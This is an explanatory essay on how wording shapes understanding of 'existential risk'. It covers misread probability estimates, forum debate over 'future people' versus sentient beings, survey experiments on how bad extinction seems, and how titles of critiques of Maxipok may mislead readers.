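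Critics can equivocate too. Showing that contented stagnation would not be a catastrophe gives no reason to worry less about extinction or tyranny. In the example of the 12 percent estimate, the criticism removes 3 percentage points and leaves 9.

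## How wording affects what readers understand

An author can use a term consistently and still leave readers with the wrong idea. Suppose a newspaper prints the headline "Philosophers attack existential risk" above an article about Maxipok. Some readers may think that "existential risk" means only the risk of extinction. A survey that asked people what the term means would reveal this mistake.

Other readers may understand the term but decide that extinction would be hardly worse than a war that killed most people, because the article describes the deaths and barely mentions the lost future. This is a moral judgement, and a different description might have changed it. To find out, researchers would have to describe the same outcome in different ways to different people.

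Still other readers may conclude that philosophers have stopped believing in such dangers, when the article reports only that some philosophers reject a rule about priorities. Researchers could test this by showing people the same criticism under different headlines and asking what they think the critics reject.

### What people take the term to mean

In 2022, the Legal Priorities Project, a research group founded by researchers at Harvard, asked how people ordinarily understand and use the term "existential risk" and what this might mean for lawmakers. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter examined the subject in *The ordinary meaning of existential risk*.

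How people understand the term matters in law because judges often give a word its ordinary meaning when a statute does not define it. Suppose a law required a ministry to report every existential risk but didn't say what one is. If most people take the term to mean a risk of extinction, the ministry could leave out permanent tyranny. If they apply it to anything that threatens a country's survival, the ministry might have to report a possible invasion. The American law of 2022 avoids the problem by defining the term.

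The word "existential" already had several meanings. President Biden's description of climate change as "a global, existential crisis" could refer to a crisis of identity, as in existentialist philosophy, or to a threat to human existence. A linguist writing for Oxford University Press (2024) suggests that it could mean both, and that the newer meaning may have developed from this overlap. The same thing happened to the linguistics term "deep structure", which once referred only to a particular level of grammatical analysis but which non-linguists now use for any hidden meaning.

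Such changes are natural, but they make it harder to tell what a speaker is claiming. Someone who hears that climate change is an existential crisis may think that it could kill everyone, that it could permanently ruin civilisation, or just that it is extremely serious. The evidence is much stronger for the last claim than for the first.

Numerical estimates make the problem worse. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. Besides extinction, this figure includes collapses and dystopias that people would survive, and disasters whose worst effects come later. It is easily misreported as a 1 in 6 chance that humanity will die out within a century.

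Suppose that half of Ord's 1 in 6 probability of existential catastrophe is for extinction. The chance of extinction would then be 1 in 12, or about 8 percent. If a journalist compared the 1 in 6 figure with a poll in which ordinary people put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, Ord would seem more than three times as pessimistic as the public. His estimate for extinction alone would be less than twice theirs, so most of the apparent disagreement would come from comparing existential catastrophe with extinction.

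People who know Bostrom's definition can also misunderstand each other if they disagree about how large a "drastic" loss is. Researchers who survey experts can prevent this by stating a threshold in the question.

Like Cotton-Barratt and Ord, *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* recommends saying "extinction risk" when that is what is meant, partly to avoid "concept creep", the gradual broadening of a term's meaning. Yet even plain words for extinction may not be interchangeable. The American survey *Public opinion about existential risk* set out to check whether people give different estimates when asked about humanity "going extinct" and "being wiped out". The estimates might differ because, if humans slowly evolved into another species, one could say that *Homo sapiens* had gone extinct, but hardly that it had been wiped out.

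### Whether "humanity" and "future people" leave out animals

The words "humanity" and "people" can also mislead readers about whose lives matter. In a discussion of Arepo's post on terminology, a commenter called Fai asked why longtermists write about "humanity" and "future people" and not about all sentient beings. Fai suspected that the reason was mainly strategic, because longtermists already have to persuade people that the distant future matters and might not want to argue about animals too.

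Another commenter, Pablo, denied that leading longtermists use the term "humanity" in a biased way. He quoted Ord, who explains that he focuses on humans because they are moral agents, not because only they count. In the same passage, Ord writes that the value of what we do depends partly on its effects on non-humans. A future in which people treated animals terribly would therefore be a poor use of humanity's potential, even if the people were happy.

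Fai replied that many readers never see this explanation, and that some who do may still think mainly of humans. Fai also pointed out that the explanation does not justify every use of the words. Even if only humans can protect the future, that is no reason to say "future people matter" when one means that all future sentient beings matter. Similarly, a doctor may be the only person who can treat a patient, but the treatment is still for the patient's benefit.

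Pablo accepted the point and distinguished two misunderstandings. Readers may take "future people" to mean only humans, or beings with similar mental abilities, when the writer means every being whose life can go well or badly. They may also take "humanity's potential" to mean the value humans could experience, when it means the value humans could create. He suggested replacing "future people" with "future sentient beings", but found no good replacement for "humanity's potential". "The potential of human agency" is more accurate, but he admitted that it doesn't sound natural.

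The second misunderstanding can change the result of a calculation. Suppose that a future contains human lives worth 100 and farmed animals whose suffering is worth −30. Its value in Ord's sense is 70, but a reader who counts only what humans experience will put it at 100. If people stopped farming animals and lost nothing by it, the value in Ord's sense would rise to 100, while the reader's figure would not change.

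Arepo defended "people" as easier to write, and mentioned that philosophers have long used "person" for more than members of our species. But he conceded that this tradition can be confusing, because philosophers also use the word in its everyday sense. Fai compared the case to "mankind", which many writers gave up for "humanity" because "man" had come to mean both human beings in general and males in particular. The comparison is apt because even if writers who used "mankind" meant to include women, readers did not necessarily think of them.

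Pablo and Fai were partly answering different questions. Pablo was right that Ord's definition does not exclude animals, while Fai was asking what the wording leads people to think about. As evidence, Fai observed that some prominent longtermists estimate how many humans the future might contain but say little about how many animals. The wording may be narrowing their attention, but they may instead think that animals matter less or that future animal numbers are too hard to predict. Researchers could test the effect of the wording by telling some people that "future people" matter and others that "future sentient beings" do, then asking both groups how to divide a budget between projects for humans and for animals.

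### How the description changes the judgement

The evidence about how people judge extinction is much better. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess that most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills nearly everyone than between that war and one that kills everyone.

An initial survey of 183 Americans found that 78 percent considered human extinction bad. They gave an average answer of 6 when asked, on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent it.

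The main experiment had 1,251 British participants. The control group considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 percent. Schubert and colleagues replaced Parfit's 99 percent with 80 percent to make humanity's recovery more plausible. They also wrote "catastrophe" instead of "nuclear war", because the cause was not important, and "no catastrophe" instead of "peace", because "peace" has pleasant associations.

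Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and everyone dying worst then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. Schubert and colleagues say that people who chose the last two find extinction "uniquely bad". Only 23 percent of the control group chose them.

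Four other groups answered the same questions about different descriptions. In the animals condition, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In the sterilisation condition, it killed nobody but left 80 or 100 percent of people unable to have children. The salience condition repeated the control description and added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, explaining that humanity could recover if some people survived but would have no future if everyone died. In the utopia condition, survivors eventually rebuilt the population, and humanity then lived for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression.

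The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and ran the control and utopia conditions with 196 Oxford students. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad:

| Condition | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Animals | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – |
| Salience | 50% | 39% | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

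The pattern is similar in both countries, except that the sterilisation condition had a smaller and statistically insignificant effect in America. These percentages exclude participants who ranked the outcomes in another order, such as those who did not think extinction was the worst. Including them lowers the British figures to 19 percent in the control condition, 39 percent in the salience condition and 67 percent in the utopia condition, so the differences remain large.

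Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences. The animals and sterilisation conditions support the first part of this explanation, because more participants found the complete loss uniquely bad when the catastrophe killed no people. The salience condition supports the second part, because a few sentences about the future doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad.

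However, the descriptions differed in more than emphasis, because the control description does not say whether humanity would recover after losing 80 percent of its population. Suppose that the lives of people now alive are worth 100 in total, that humanity's long-term future is worth *F*, and that the chance of recovery is *p*. The three outcomes are then worth 100 + *F*, 20 + *pF* and 0. Extinction is uniquely bad if

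20 + *pF* > 80 + (1 − *p*)*F*,

which is the same as

(2*p* − 1)*F* > 60.

If the chance of recovery after 80 percent of people die is 50 percent or less, going from 80 to 100 percent dying can never be the greater loss, however much the future is worth. Suppose the present population is worth 100 points and the future is worth 1,000. With a 90 percent chance of recovery, going from no catastrophe to 80 percent dying loses 180 points, and going from 80 to 100 percent loses another 920. With a 40 percent chance, the losses are 680 and 420. A participant could therefore care a great deal about future generations and still give the majority's answer, because they expected the smaller catastrophe to destroy most of the future as well.

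Participants in the utopia condition read that humanity recovers, which removes this doubt. Part of the rise from 23 to 77 percent may therefore be a reasonable response to new information. The salience condition is closer to a test of emphasis alone, because participants read only that recovery is possible. But even this may have reassured people who had assumed that civilisation would never return.

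The researchers also tested 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, most of whom had presumably thought about extinction before. Among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 86 percent found extinction uniquely bad in the control condition and 95 percent did in the utopia condition, but the difference was not statistically significant. Thinking about extinction may make people's views depend less on the description. But people who already found extinction uniquely bad may have been more likely to take up the cause.

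*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), the researchers' Practical Ethics post about their results, suggests that the public's views on how bad extinction would be may be "relatively unstable", possibly because the questions are hard and most people have not thought much about them. The public deliberation that *Democratising Risk* recommends would give people time to notice what a short description leaves out. It would not avoid the problem entirely, because people may reach different conclusions if their briefing papers describe only the deaths than if the papers also describe the lost future.

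### Judgements that are harder to change

Some opinions about extinction are harder to change. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought society should devote far more resources to preventing extinction, but considered this only one of several important issues. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 percent, and people said the chance would have to be around 30 percent for prevention to be the highest priority. Giving participants reasons to reconsider prevention's relative importance had little effect.

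This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because Coleman and colleagues asked a different question. Someone who has read about a long and happy future may agree that extinction would be uniquely bad, but still want the government to spend more on hospitals because extinction seems unlikely. People also have settled opinions about hospitals, but few have compared the death of 80 percent of humanity with the death of everyone.

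The two sets of results suggest that a better description can help people see what would be lost in extinction, but may not change what they want their government to do first. They also show why misreading Ord's estimate matters, since someone told that the chance of extinction is 1 in 6 would think it much closer to the 30 percent threshold than someone told 1 in 12.

Whether a message moves people to act is a separate question from whether they understand it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about the risks of AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests several reasons: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and they can't connect a story about extinction with their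 own lives.

This is useful evidence for a campaigner choosing a leaflet, but it doesn't show that people misunderstood the messages about existential risk. They may have understood the messages and found the risk too remote or unlikely to act on. A message can also succeed because people misunderstand it. A leaflet that led parents to believe AI would certainly kill their children within five years might mobilise many of them, but it would explain existential risk very badly.

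The result also does not settle whether talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI already does. The study compared how well different messages mobilise people. To test for distraction, researchers would need to show some people stories about extinction and check whether they worried less about jobs than people who had not seen them.

### When a narrow criticism sounds like a rejection

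Readers who understand "existential risk" correctly can still misjudge what its critics reject. For example, MacAskill and Assadi titled their paper arguing against Maxipok *Beyond Existential Risk*, and titled their summary of it *Against Maxipok*, with the subtitle "Existential risk isn't everything".

The summary's title is more accurate than the paper's because it names the rule the authors reject, Maxipok. But many people have never heard of Maxipok and have to rely mostly on the subtitle. It implies that existential risk matters but isn't all that matters, which is roughly what the authors think. The paper's title names the concept of existential risk instead of the rule, and "beyond" is ambiguous. A school that moves beyond textbooks may still use them alongside other materials, or it may have stopped using them.

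The openings of the summary and the paper also matter because some readers stop there. The summary first says that Maxipok makes reducing existential risk "the overwhelming focus" and that this depends on an implicit view of future value. It soon turns to the world government that prevents extinction but does lasting harm. The authors write that people who "totally prioritised" reducing existential risk would support this government and so save the world in a way that makes it worse. A reader who overlooks the word "totally" could easily think the authors consider reducing existential risk harmful.

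The paper corrects this impression only in its last paragraph: "None of this makes existential risk reduction less valuable in absolute terms." Moving that sentence to the beginning would help anyone who reads only the first few lines.

In his comments on the forum version of the summary, Cotton-Barratt complained that its framing treats the rule of thumb and what he calls strong Maxipok as the same thing. He worried that this would make it harder to discuss the rule of thumb, which he thinks may be valuable even if strong Maxipok is false. He also compared the argument to a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone switches between a claim that is easy to defend and a bolder one.

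His complaint is about two versions of a rule, but readers could make a similar mistake about the concept of existential risk. Someone might read that Maxipok is not always right, remember this as "Maxipok is useless", and later repeat it as "existential risk doesn't matter". MacAskill and Assadi defend only the first claim.

Clear cases of readers being misled by the title are hard to find. One commenter on the summary wrote that the main problem with Maxipok is that it assumes we know how to reduce existential risk. For AI, the commenter said, we don't know whether to slow development down or to press on and solve alignment before someone else builds a dangerous system. This objection is much broader than the paper's, because it affects anyone who wants to reduce existential risk, whether or not they put it first. But the commenter does not attribute it to the paper, so it is not evidence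 that the title misled anyone.

No experiment seems to have tested whether readers take a criticism like this for a rejection of the whole idea. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give people the same summary under different titles, with the sentence about absolute value at the beginning or the end, and ask whether the authors think reducing existential risk is still important. The answer is in the summary, so the researchers could count how many people got it wrong. Until someone does this, the claim that such titles mislead readers is a reasonable guess.

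### What evidence about wording can prove

Many people think a light year is a length of time. If a survey found that most people think this, it would show that the term communicates badly, and a science writer might decide to give distances in kilometres. It would not show anything wrong with the definition, which is the distance light travels in a year. Likewise, if most people take "existential risk" to mean extinction risk, that is a reason to explain or replace the term, but not to think Bostrom's definition is incoherent.

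To show that a definition is incoherent, a critic has to derive a contradiction from it, for example by showing that it classifies the same event both as an existential catastrophe and as not one. A survey cannot do this, even if it finds that many people are confused. A survey also cannot prove that a definition is coherent, because people can find a phrase easy to understand without noticing that it contradicts itself.

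Evidence about people's judgements bears more closely on the definitions, because some definitions require comparing an event with extinction. Under the lost expected value formula with a threshold of 50 percent, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than half the expected value that extinction would destroy. Schubert and colleagues asked almost the same question. Anyone who thinks the difference between no catastrophe and 80 percent of people dying is greater than the difference between 80 percent dying and extinction thinks that 80 percent dying is more than half as bad as extinction.

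In the British control group, 77 percent gave that answer, compared with 23 percent in the utopia condition. If those who gave it measured value in the same way, the formula would imply that a catastrophe killing 80 percent of people was existential. The formula was the same and equally exact for both groups, but their views of the future differed, partly because the utopia condition told participants that humanity would recover.

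Anyone who asks the public to apply such a definition should therefore say what happens after the catastrophe, including whether people recover and how long the future might last. Different audiences may also need different words. "Human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation" is easier to understand than "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", and may be better for a newspaper. But it leaves out a permanent tyranny under which civilisation continues, so a newspaper that used it to report Ord's 1 in 6 would describe only part of the risk he estimated.
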